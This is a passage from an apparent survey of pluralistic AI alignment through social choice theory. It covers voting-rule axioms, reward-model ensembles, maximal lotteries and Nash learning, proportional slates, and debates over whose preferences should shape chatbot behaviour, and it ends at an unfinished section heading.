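The exponential case requires a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get when the two match, as they roughly do when developers sample responses from the model they are about to train. The results take average utility as the goal and assume that a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone. They also apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranked models by the same Bradley-Terry fit, so its top model could in theory be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

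### How far Arrow's theorem reaches

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) drew a broader conclusion from Arrow's theorem, that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically through RLHF.

The Bradley-Terry scores used in RLHF are numbers, so the ranking they produce is transitive. If the scores are unrestricted, the ranking also respects unanimity, and no annotator is a dictator. By Arrow's theorem, independence of irrelevant alternatives must therefore fail, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simple example in which it does. The 23 voters provide another. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on comparisons between A and B puts A ahead by 0.09. Adding the comparisons with C puts B ahead by 0.23, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

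This is a weakness when the other responses are an arbitrary sample from a language model, as the problem with near-duplicates shows. But every familiar voting rule violates the same condition, and democratic elections are still possible. The analogy with elections is also loose. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how differences between the two settings affect the classic theorems, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that the options in alignment are settings of a model's many parameters, not a short list of candidates. Mishra is right that no voting rule is uniquely correct, but the three rankings from the 23 voters illustrate this more directly than Arrow's theorem does.

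Mishra also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, who proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while giving at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own. In Mishra's example, an AI system can say that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), or that the matter is complicated (3). Person A ranks these 3, 1, 2 and has the final say between 1 and 3. Person B ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the final say between 2 and 3.

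These preferences don't conflict. A's decision puts 3 above 1 and B's puts 2 above 3, so output 2 wins without overriding any unanimous preference. They would conflict if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3. The two decisions would still put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, but both people would prefer 1 to 2, which completes a cycle. Sen's theorem is sound, but it applies only where a single output has to serve both people.

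Mishra recommends building models for narrower groups of users, which resembles steerable pluralism, and publishing the voting rule in each model's documentation. The second recommendation doesn't depend on either theorem. Because of the Borda result, developers would have a specific rule to publish, at least for how they train the reward model.

### What the roadmap and the axioms each leave out

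Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap defines properties of a model's answers, which an evaluator can measure once the model exists. The axioms apply to the method that produces the model, so they can expose a fault before the model is trained. An evaluator who finds that a model covers few views might blame the data, when the cause is a reward model that no amount of data would fix. Naming the rule also lets people challenge it. For example, a group that loses out under Borda count can ask for a different rule, but the roadmap names no rule to challenge.

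However, a method that fails an axiom is only shown to go wrong in at least one case. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, object that such guarantees usually concern the worst case and ignore how real data are distributed, so they can rule out methods that would work well in practice. This is a fair criticism of the results on unanimity and distortion, which use preferences chosen to make the methods fail. A reward model can also satisfy an axiom and still produce a chatbot whose policy doesn't, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

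The axioms also barely constrain how a single answer should present disagreement. If the only two candidates are an answer calling abortion acceptable and one calling it wrong, Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs all choose the first, because slightly more people prefer it. An answer that explains both positions would be a third candidate, and it would win only if enough annotators liked it. No axiom discussed here requires an answer to mention the 41% of Americans who consider abortion morally wrong. Conitzer and colleagues' bulleted list of winning answers comes closest, but it would still omit how many people hold each view and how strong the evidence for it is.

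## Methods that represent several views with formal guarantees

Conitzer and colleagues note that a voting rule can choose several responses, or a probability distribution over responses, instead of a single answer. This suits language models because they already answer partly at random. They add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any one answer omits relevant considerations on one side. Social choice researchers have designed rules of both kinds for language models and proved what each one guarantees. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote the results on near-duplicates and reversed unanimous preferences, helped develop three of the methods.

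### Proportional slates of statements

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for summarizing the opinions of n people in a slate of k statements. Earlier systems picked from statements that participants had written, whereas this method has a language model write new ones, which may express common ground that no participant put into words.

The slate should satisfy an axiom called balanced justified representation. The organizer assigns each person to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down). A group has a justified complaint if, for some rating θ:

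- the group contains at least n/k people,
- there is a statement, on the slate or not, that all of them would rate θ or higher, and
- all of them rate their assigned statements below θ.

The slate satisfies the axiom if some assignment leaves no group with a justified complaint. Fish and colleagues build such a slate one statement at a time. With 100 people and five statements, the process works as follows:

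1. Among the people not yet assigned, find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

Suppose a group did have a justified complaint, based on a statement that all its members rate θ or higher. In the round that first assigned one of its members, the whole group was still available, so the process could have chosen that statement, whose 20th-highest rating was at least θ. The statement it chose had a 20th-highest rating at least as high, so everyone assigned in that round rates their statement θ or higher. That includes the group's own member, which contradicts the complaint.

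The result resembles an Overton-pluralistic answer, but an Overton answer need only include each reasonable view once. In a balanced slate, an outlook shared by 60 of 100 people can take up three of the five statements, so readers can see roughly how common it is. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), which lets statements have costs, explains that without balance, a slate with one statement for a position and one against could pass even if far more people held one view than the other.

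However, when five statements represent 100 people, a view needs at least 20 supporters to have a claim to one of them, regardless of how reasonable the view is. The number of statements therefore determines how much support a view needs. Even for groups that are large enough, the guarantee is modest, because a group has no valid complaint once one of its members is satisfied.

The proof also assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's ratings of example statements on a seven-point scale, it was off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 87% of the time. As a safeguard for important decisions, they suggest letting participants vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements gives a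 group a justified complaint.

A model can also read only so many people's opinions at once. If it can consider only slightly fewer than n/k people at a time, no process can guarantee the axiom. With up to n/8 people at a time, the number of requests may have to grow exponentially with n. These proofs rely on contrived preferences, and if preferences instead have limited complexity d (their VC dimension, a standard measure in learning theory), random samples are enough, however large the population. The sample size needed for a failure probability of δ is proportional to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)). For five statements, k⁴ alone is 625, so sampling helps only with very large populations.

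In August 2024, the researchers tried the process on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their own view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that maximized the average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 got a statement they had rated 5 or 6, and only one got a statement they had rated below 3.

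Asking GPT-4o directly for a representative slate worked nearly as well. With that slate, 78 people were assigned a statement they rated 5 or 6, and three were assigned one they rated below 3. The researchers also looked for justified complaints by testing each slate against the statements on the other. A complaint is justified if at least 20 people all rated a rival statement at some level or higher and their assigned statements below that level. The largest group that did so had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for the slate requested directly. Testing only ten statements cannot prove that either slate satisfies the axiom. The group of five gave the top rating to a statement that called for criminalizing abortion in all cases, a view with too little support for a place on the slate.

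### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A rule can also choose probabilities. Suppose two models answer the same prompt and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. A maximal lottery is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every possible rival (with ties counted as half a win). Formally, let M(y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. A policy p is a maximal lottery if

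average of M(y, y′) ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and y′ drawn from q, for every policy q.

Among the 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. Against a rival that always answers B, for example, the lottery wins by 1 vote with probability 3/11 and loses by 3 with probability 1/11, so its expected margin is zero. The lottery chooses C, the Borda count winner, least often.

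The probabilities don't measure how many people favor each option. The first-choice shares are 8/23 for A, 9/23 (39%) for B and 6/23 for C, but the lottery picks B 64% of the time. If one option beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the lottery always picks it. With people split 54–46 on whether abortion is acceptable, it would pick "acceptable" every time. A maximal lottery mixes answers only when majorities conflict or tie, so it isn't a form of distributional pluralism.

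Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward this policy. It replaces the reward model with one that predicts which of two responses people prefer, and trains the policy against versions of itself. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the training objective leads to a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. In practice, developers add a KL penalty, as in RLHF.

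The same paper tested the idea by training Gemma 2 2B to name a favorite color. In the first test, three-fifths of the simulated people ranked the colors blue, red, green, and the rest ranked them red, green, blue. RLHF made the model answer red almost every time, because red has the highest Borda count, while a variant of Nash learning made it answer blue. Removing green switched the RLHF model's answer to blue but didn't change the Nash model's answer. In another test, the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle. The Nash model then gave each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model answered green. These results match the theory well, but in the first test the Nash model almost never answered red, the favorite of two-fifths of the people.

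*Jackpot!* also cites a proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilities. An option's probability still depends on which other options are available. If C were not available to the 23 voters, A would beat B by one vote, and A's probability would rise from 27% to 100%. A voter can also hurt an option by ranking it higher. If one of the two people who rank the options C, B, A moved A above B, A's margin over B would grow from 1 to 3, and A's probability would fall from 27% to 23%. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

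A policy that gives one answer can guarantee a win rate of at most 50%, since its rival could be identical. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy that gives k responses can achieve a rate of k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four responses. Sampling a Nash policy several times does not achieve this rate. On abortion, it would give the same answer every time, so the 46% would still not be offered the answer they prefer. Offering both answers would let everyone find the one they prefer, which makes the lottery approach more like slates and Overton pluralism.

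### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a set of k reward functions with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt, let p* be the share of people who prefer y, and let p̂ be the total weight of the reward functions that score y higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

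average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε,

where the average is over prompts and over pairs of responses from the starting model. On abortion, one reward function that prefers answer A, with a weight of 54%, and another that prefers B, with 46%, would be perfectly calibrated. The developer would then train a separate policy on each reward function, so neither view would disappear in training.

Unlike methods that cluster people or learn each user's tastes, this one doesn't need to know who made which choice. It needs only the share of people who chose each response, and it allows the same person to side with different reward functions on different topics. The drawback is that very different populations can produce the same shares. This ensemble, for example, is perfectly calibrated to the 23 voters:

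| Reward function's ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/23 |
| B, C, A | 5/23 |
| C, A, B | 4/23 |
| C, B, A | 6/23 |

The weights reproduce all three votes: 12 of 23 for A over B, 13 for B over C, and 15 for C over A. But reward functions with 10/23 of the weight rank C first, while 6/23 of the voters do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee accuracy about people's favorites among larger sets, and that no method could recover those favorites from pairwise data. Developers would have to ask people to rank several responses or choose the best one.

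### How many reward functions an ensemble needs

For m responses to one prompt, there is always a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 reward functions, so three responses need at most four. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always find such an ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, even when it has the exact share for every pair.

Not every table of shares can come from consistent rankings. With three responses, any ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three shares must add up to between 1 and 2. The number of constraints grows with the number of responses. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether a table satisfies them all would also solve the classic hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backward.

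For any ε, an ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions (rounded up) is enough for approximate calibration, regardless of how many people or responses there are. The proof takes the reward functions of k people drawn at random and weights each by 1/k. If a share p* of the population prefers y, the share in the sample has a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error of a random ensemble is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one ensemble has an error within that bound.

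For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives 25 reward functions. A typical error of 1 point would require 2,500. Eight reward functions guarantee only that the typical error is at most about 18 points. Nobody can carry out the procedure in the proof, because it requires people's true reward functions, which are unknown.

A well-calibrated ensemble could still contain a reward function that endorses things nearly everyone rejects. To rule this out, the researchers define a disagreement score Φ, which is how often a reward function disagrees with a random person about a random pair. For a chosen number c ≥ 2, they call a reward function an outlier if

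Φ > c × Φ_min + (c + 1)√ε,

where Φ_min is the lowest score that any reward function could achieve. They proved that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(c − 1), and that removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(c − 1))². The developer doesn't need any new data for this. It is enough to discard the reward functions that deviate most from the ensemble's combined predictions, up to that weight, and rescale the rest.

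Suppose the best possible reward function disagrees with people 5% of the time, and the ensemble's typical error is 2 percentage points. With c = 6, an outlier is a reward function that disagrees with people more than 44% of the time. Outliers then have at most 20% of the weight, and without them the typical error is at most 22 percentage points.

The guarantee weakens quickly as disagreement increases. In the four datasets the researchers used, the average majority on a pair was between 63% and 84%, so Φ_min is at least 16% in the least divided dataset and at least 37% in the most divided. No score can exceed 100%, so c has to be below 2.7 in the most divided dataset, and the theorem then allows outliers to have 59% of the weight. The definition also does not distinguish a dangerous reward function from one that represents an unusual but reasonable minority, since it depends only on how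 often each disagrees with other people.

### Training and testing an ensemble

Because exact solutions are out of reach, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues build the ensemble step by step:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of people who preferred each response, not just the majority's choice.
2. For every pair, subtract the ensemble's prediction from the true share.
3. Train a new reward model to predict these remaining errors, which makes it concentrate on the pairs the ensemble gets most wrong.
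4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to minimize the squared error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the ensemble reaches the chosen size or stops improving on held-out data.

No theorem guarantees that this procedure finds a well-calibrated ensemble, so the evidence for it is experimental. The researchers trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. In one of the datasets, PersonalLLM, the judges are other reward models rather than people.

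| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges per comparison | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

They compared each ensemble with a hypothetical reward function that matches the majority on every pair, the best any single function can do on this measure. Ensembles of only two to four reward models had lower error on held-out prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement tapered off at around six models.

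This comparison is easier to win than it looks. If the majority on a pair is m, the hypothetical function has an error of (1 − m)². Two exactly opposite reward functions with equal weights would predict a 50–50 split on every pair, for an error of (m − ½)². The difference between the second error and the first is m − ¾, so this useless ensemble has the lower error whenever the average majority is below 75%. Its error would be much lower on MultiPref and nearly the same on HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM. The Reddit result is the most convincing because the ensemble's error would be clearly higher there. A tougher test would have included an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, whose predicted probabilities can also match a 54–46 split, even though a policy trained on its scores may not.

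The researchers tested the ensembles without training any chatbots on them. They generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and checked how differently the reward models ranked them. The rankings varied, though least on the Reddit data. In the published examples, however, the differences were mostly stylistic. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five reward models selected five cautious answers that sided with neither believers nor skeptics and differed mainly in length and emphasis. This fits the finding by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that most disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 has little to do with moral issues. It may also reflect the candidate responses, since a reward model can't select a view that none of them expresses.

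### Using the ensemble for each form of pluralism

Once a developer has trained a policy on each reward function, there are several ways to use them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues describe three, based on the roadmap:

- **Overton:** Collect a response from every policy, then list them all or merge them into one answer.
- **Steerable:** Choose the policy that best matches what the user says they want.
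- **Distributional:** Pick a policy at random, in proportion to its weight, and give its response.

Calibration helps the distributional use most. With two possible responses, the output matches the population's preferences as long as each policy nearly always gives the response its reward function prefers, but with more responses it may not, as the ensemble for the 23 voters showed. For steering, someone first has to work out which view each policy represents, because the training produces reward functions without labels. An Overton-style list would not show the weights unless the developer added them, and a small ensemble could omit a view that few people hold.

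The researchers also caution that calibration may be the wrong approach for highly contested issues, and they consider a neutral answer or a refusal often safer. By that standard, a developer shouldn't use the distributional mode for questions about abortion. The method seems better suited to creative work and matters of taste, where variety is welcome and nobody is misled by which answer they get.

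### Matching people's first choices

The shares that pairwise calibration can get wrong are the target of Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Let w(y) be the share of people who rank response y first. The researchers want a rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** The policy respects unanimous preferences.
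- **Population-proportional alignment:** Every response gets a probability of at least α × w(y), where α is as close to 1 as possible.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** A group that misreports its preferences can raise its favorite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

One simple rule satisfies all four: pick a person at random and give that person's favorite response. But a developer with only pairwise data doesn't know people's favorites. Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit. Let u(y) be the share of people who prefer y to its strongest opponent. Everyone who ranks y first is among them, so w(y) can't exceed u(y). The policy gives each response a probability proportional to its limit,

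π(y) = u(y) / (sum of all the limits),

and α is then at least 1 divided by that sum.

Among the 23 voters, A's strongest opponent is C, and 8 voters prefer A to C. The limits are therefore 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C, which add up to 29/23. Each option is guaranteed a probability of at least 23/29, or about 79%, of its share of first choices. The table compares the probabilities under this rule with those from the other two methods.

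| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' first choices | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Random choice from the four-part calibrated ensemble | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 28% | 38% | 34% |

With two responses, the limits equal the true shares, so the policy would reproduce the 54–46 split on abortion exactly. The guarantee gets weaker as responses are added. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair among M responses. Any two responses could then each be the favorite of half the population, if one half's ranking is the reverse of the other's. Any policy must give at least one response a probability of 1/M or less, and that response might be the favorite of 50% of people. Therefore, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its true share, which is 10% for 20 responses.

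The protection against manipulation varies by case. The nine voters who rank B first can't raise its 38% by reordering A and C, whereas under Borda count two of them could make B win. In the worst case, a group with a share w of the voters could push its favorite's probability to (1 + w)/2, or 55% for a group of 10%.

The axiom on proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If one response beats every other by majority, a rule that always picks it never picks anyone else's favorite. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the policy toward the response with the highest limit, which is the majority winner if one exists. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional version gave each film a chance of being picked that was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first. People preferred its picks to random ones 60% of the time. RLHF and Nash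 learning reached 78% and 77%, but each gave no chance to some film that was somebody's favorite.

The researchers also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences over ten colors, and on GPT-4.1's judgments for groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table shows how often people or GPT-4.1, as modeled in each test, preferred the fine-tuned model's responses to the original's. It also shows the lowest ratio, across groups, of a group's share of the responses to its share of the population.

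| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest ratio, proportional | Lowest ratio, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

DPO stands for direct preference optimization. The proportional method came closer to proportionality in every test, but only slightly in the expertise test. Even in the color test, one group's favorite appeared at only 9% of the rate that the group's size would justify. The measure also counts only people's first choices, so a policy can score well while giving no weight to a compromise that everyone ranks second.

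### Vetoes over policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) treat policies as the options being voted on. They adapt economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core, under which any x% of people should be able to veto x% of the options. Because there are infinitely many policies, they use volume to measure the share a group can veto. A policy that no group can veto is also close to Pareto optimal, because everyone together can veto a policy that is noticeably worse for all of them than another.

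When a question about abortion has two possible answers, A and B, a policy is the probability of giving answer A, from 0% to 100%. The 54% of people who prefer A can veto the lowest 54% of that range, and the 46% who prefer B can veto the highest 46%. The only policy left gives A 54% of the time. The veto rule therefore produces distributional pluralism here, although its definition doesn't mention matching a population.

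The match depends on how the options are set up. Suppose the model can also give a reworded copy of answer A that people like just as much. Each policy now has three probabilities, so the possible policies form a triangle, and most of its area consists of policies that rarely give B. The same vetoes leave policies in which A and its copy appear 73% of the time and B only 27%. Measuring by volume therefore has the same problem with near-duplicates as Borda count. The method also requires each person's reward function, which personalized models do not yet predict reliably.

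## Whether the three forms avoid collective choice

Each of the roadmap's three forms depends on a prior decision that people disagree about: how much support makes an answer reasonable, which perspectives users may choose, or whose opinions the model should match. The need for a collective decision is less obvious here than with slates, lotteries and vetoes, which are openly rules for making one, because the three forms let a model reflect a disagreement without settling it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge all three difficulties and call for "continued normative discussions" about what to align models to.

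### Three decisions a developer has to make

Suppose a user asks who won the 2020 US presidential election, and 30% of the people in a survey believe that Donald Trump did. If the developer counts any view with 10% support as reasonable, an Overton-pluralistic model presents Trump's victory as one of two reasonable answers. With a threshold of 40%, it answers only that Joe Biden won. If the developer gives conclusive evidence priority over popularity, the model gives that answer at any threshold. But the 30% don't accept that the evidence is conclusive, so they will dispute the developer's decision as well as the election result. On abortion, the developer has no evidence comparable to a vote count.

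The list of permitted perspectives matters just as much. A parent might ask a steerable model for advice about a gay teenager and tell it to answer as a pastor who believes therapy can change sexual orientation. If the developer allows this perspective, the model may recommend conversion therapy. If not, it refuses or answers from another perspective. Some people would see the refusal as religious discrimination, and others would see the advice as a danger to the child. A developer who allows every perspective isn't neutral either, because that choice favors the first group.

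The choice of reference population can reverse a model's most common answer. In the example of car-free streets, 50% of the city's residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Suppose an equal number of people commute into the city, and their views split 10%, 20% and 70%, in the same order. A model that matches residents and commuters together argues for current access 45% of the time, making that its most common answer. The city can't settle the matter by a vote until someone decides whether commuters may vote.

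Pluralism therefore moves the collective choice to an earlier stage. This can still be an improvement, because many people who consider abortion wrong would agree that the opposite view is reasonable, and one threshold can cover thousands of questions. People whose own views fall just outside the window are the least likely to accept the threshold.

### When people can receive different answers

The best argument for the framework is that much disagreement needs no common outcome. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes recent work on pluralistic alignment as removing the need for a unified target, since different stakeholders can set their own. If one user wants short answers and another wants long ones, a vote would only make one of them worse off. A large share of chatbot requests are probably like this, since much of the disagreement in preference data concerns things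 like length and complexity.

Conitzer and colleagues make a similar point about a group voting on where to have dinner. If the diners disagree strongly, they can split up and go to different restaurants they like, instead of forcing the minority to go somewhere it really dislikes. In the same way, each country could build an AI system from its own citizens' feedback, or developers could collect the feedback first and then form groups. People whom an existing system serves badly could also pool their resources and build another. Cooperative game theory, which studies how groups form and break apart, can help analyze such decisions.

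Conitzer and colleagues point out that the restaurant analogy has limits. Using separate AI systems for different groups may divide people unnecessarily. The US federal government may want a single system that affects all its citizens, and adopting two would be "tantamount to splitting the country in two". Unlike restaurants, AI systems may also have to deal with one another, and systems with different goals could conflict.

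The analogy also works best when a choice affects only the people who make it. A chatbot that tells users an election was stolen may affect many people who never use it. Someone has to decide which disagreements are private enough for each person to get their own answer, and people will disagree about that too.

### When a system can take only one action

An assistant can describe three positions on car-free streets, but an agent that controls the traffic barriers has to open or close them. Sorensen and colleagues expect their definitions to extend to actions. Their examples are agents that users can customize and models of how drivers behave, but neither involves one agent acting for people who disagree.

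In that situation, each form leaves part of the problem unsolved. An agent can set out the options and wait for approval, but then whoever approves makes the choice. A steerable agent has to follow somebody's instructions. An agent that acts at random, in proportion to people's views, gives everyone a chance of getting their way, and there is a moral case for something like this. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need the same appointment and one has a claim twice as strong, a weighted lottery would give that patient a two-thirds chance and the other a one-third chance. But somebody has to judge the strength of the claims, and few people would want a lottery if one patient's life were in danger.

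Another approach is to give each party its own agent and let the agents negotiate. *Fair Agents* (2026) describes a design in which agents for groups such as students, parents and institutions make recommendations, and another agent builds a consensus. The paper objects that such methods assume people can state their values as fixed policies, and that researchers have paid too little attention to eliciting and revising those values. In the experiments of *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), the ethical principles given to individual agents heavily shaped how they negotiated and divided resources, so whoever chooses those principles partly chooses the result. The paper also argues that no debate protocol can guarantee a collectively fair outcome.

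*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* refers to a separate argument that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. Even if that is correct, the city still has to decide what to do about its streets, and some ways of deciding are fairer than others.

Bao, Huang and colleagues propose in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that a system facing stable disagreement should preserve several positions, adapt to a legitimate context, or call for a participatory decision. This division is sensible because it combines Overton and steerable pluralism with collective choice for cases that neither can handle. In their example, a hospital's compliance lead wants a quick briefing for the board about a spreadsheet that a contractor may have leaked. Patients have a stake in the agent's response but take no part in the conversation.

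Current models may not recognize such situations reliably. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement among stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the problem properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The test was a small pilot meant to expose failures, so it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

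An agent that can take only one action can still be open about the disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that pluralism requires conflicts of value to be visible in deliberation, which is a condition on the interaction rather than on the distribution of outputs. An agent that closes a street could explain who objected and why it went ahead. The street would still be closed, but the objectors would know that the agent had considered their views.

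### Fair processes for choosing principles

When a collective choice is unavoidable, the people it disappoints need a reason to accept it. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that the usual goals of alignment fail to provide one. In their view, telling an AI system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved. It also does not address the need to justify the system's behavior to everyone affected, including people with different beliefs about value. Gabriel and Keeling would instead align AI with principles that result from a fair process.

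The argument builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which holds that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, rather than the true ones. One possible way to choose them is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own position in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that the public can evaluate principles more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. Behind the veil, people setting the threshold for reasonable answers would not know whether their own views were popular, so they would have a reason to protect minorities.

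This position responds to the problem of the three decisions more directly than the other philosophical positions do, because people can accept a fair process without changing their minds about the issue. However, they also disagree about which processes are fair. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, suggest that neither purely democratic nor purely expert approaches may be sufficient, and favor hybrids, which someone would have to design. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all lack political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality.

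People can accept a collective decision without agreeing on what makes it fair, as voters often do when they lose an election. But those voters had a say in the outcome, and most people who use AI systems have had no comparable say in how those systems behave.

People may also not need to agree on principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that people with different principles can still agree about particular cases, and proposes that models learn from the answers these people share. A Catholic and a secular liberal would probably both want a chatbot to refuse to help a stalker find a woman who has had an abortion. The method is less useful for cases on which people disagree.

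### Standards for a role instead of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that alignment should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with context, and that some values may be incommensurable. Combining preferences therefore may not show what is good for people or what they would find acceptable. For instance, someone may prefer an answer that calls abortion wrong but also think that an assistant shouldn't press that view on strangers. Their choice between two answers doesn't separate these judgments.

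Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the relevant stakeholders negotiate those standards. This casts doubt on distributional pluralism for assistants, since people don't expect a good librarian to give each visitor the opinion of a randomly chosen resident. Stakeholders could also realistically hope to agree, because people on both sides of the abortion debate may want much the same from a librarian.

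However, people can also disagree about the standards for a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize this and prefer approaches based on agreement over simply adding up preferences. If some stakeholders never agree, the developer needs a rule for going ahead without their agreement. A social choice theorist could reply that voting rules work on judgments as well as preferences. For example, a jury could vote on whether a response meets the standard of a good assistant. Developers can use the critique to ask people a better question, but they still have to combine the answers.

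### What annotators' judgments are for

How to combine people's judgments depends on why those judgments matter. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension:** They apply the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. The developer can overrule them whenever it disagrees.
- **Evidence:** They help the developer find out a fact, or what a community believes.
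- **Authority:** They decide on behalf of the public, like a "mini-legislature". Their judgments count because of whom they represent, and not because they are correct.

According to Coyne, OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the extension model. OpenAI selected labelers partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, though it did not apply this cutoff strictly. Jury learning fits the authority model, since its creators wrote that no classifier could please every user and that "we have to make a choice".

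Mixing the roles can defeat their purpose. A developer that recruits a representative sample and then removes people who disagree with the company no longer has a representative sample. It may also appear to share responsibility with the public for decisions that it still controls. Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question:

| Question | Annotators' role | Suitable annotators |
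|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or good judges of the community's views |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers' tastes | People who judge as the developer would |
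| Should the model name the winner of the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority | A random, representative sample |

This is the most useful of the four positions for a developer, because it shows where collective choice is needed and where it would be a mistake, such as in setting a drug dosage. But sorting questions this way is difficult. Coyne accepts that the election question has a factual answer, but would let the public decide whether to refuse to answer it, on grounds of democratic legitimacy. A panel could then vote to withhold a fact, and anyone who considered the question purely factual would reject the panel's authority.

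Coyne also leaves open how to weigh one quality of a response against another, and suggests asking which of the three roles should govern that decision. This moves the choice up another level. A random sample has authority, at most, over the population it came from. An American panel has no obvious right to decide what a chatbot tells Indonesians, so the authority model needs a reference population too.

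### Roles, deliberation and power

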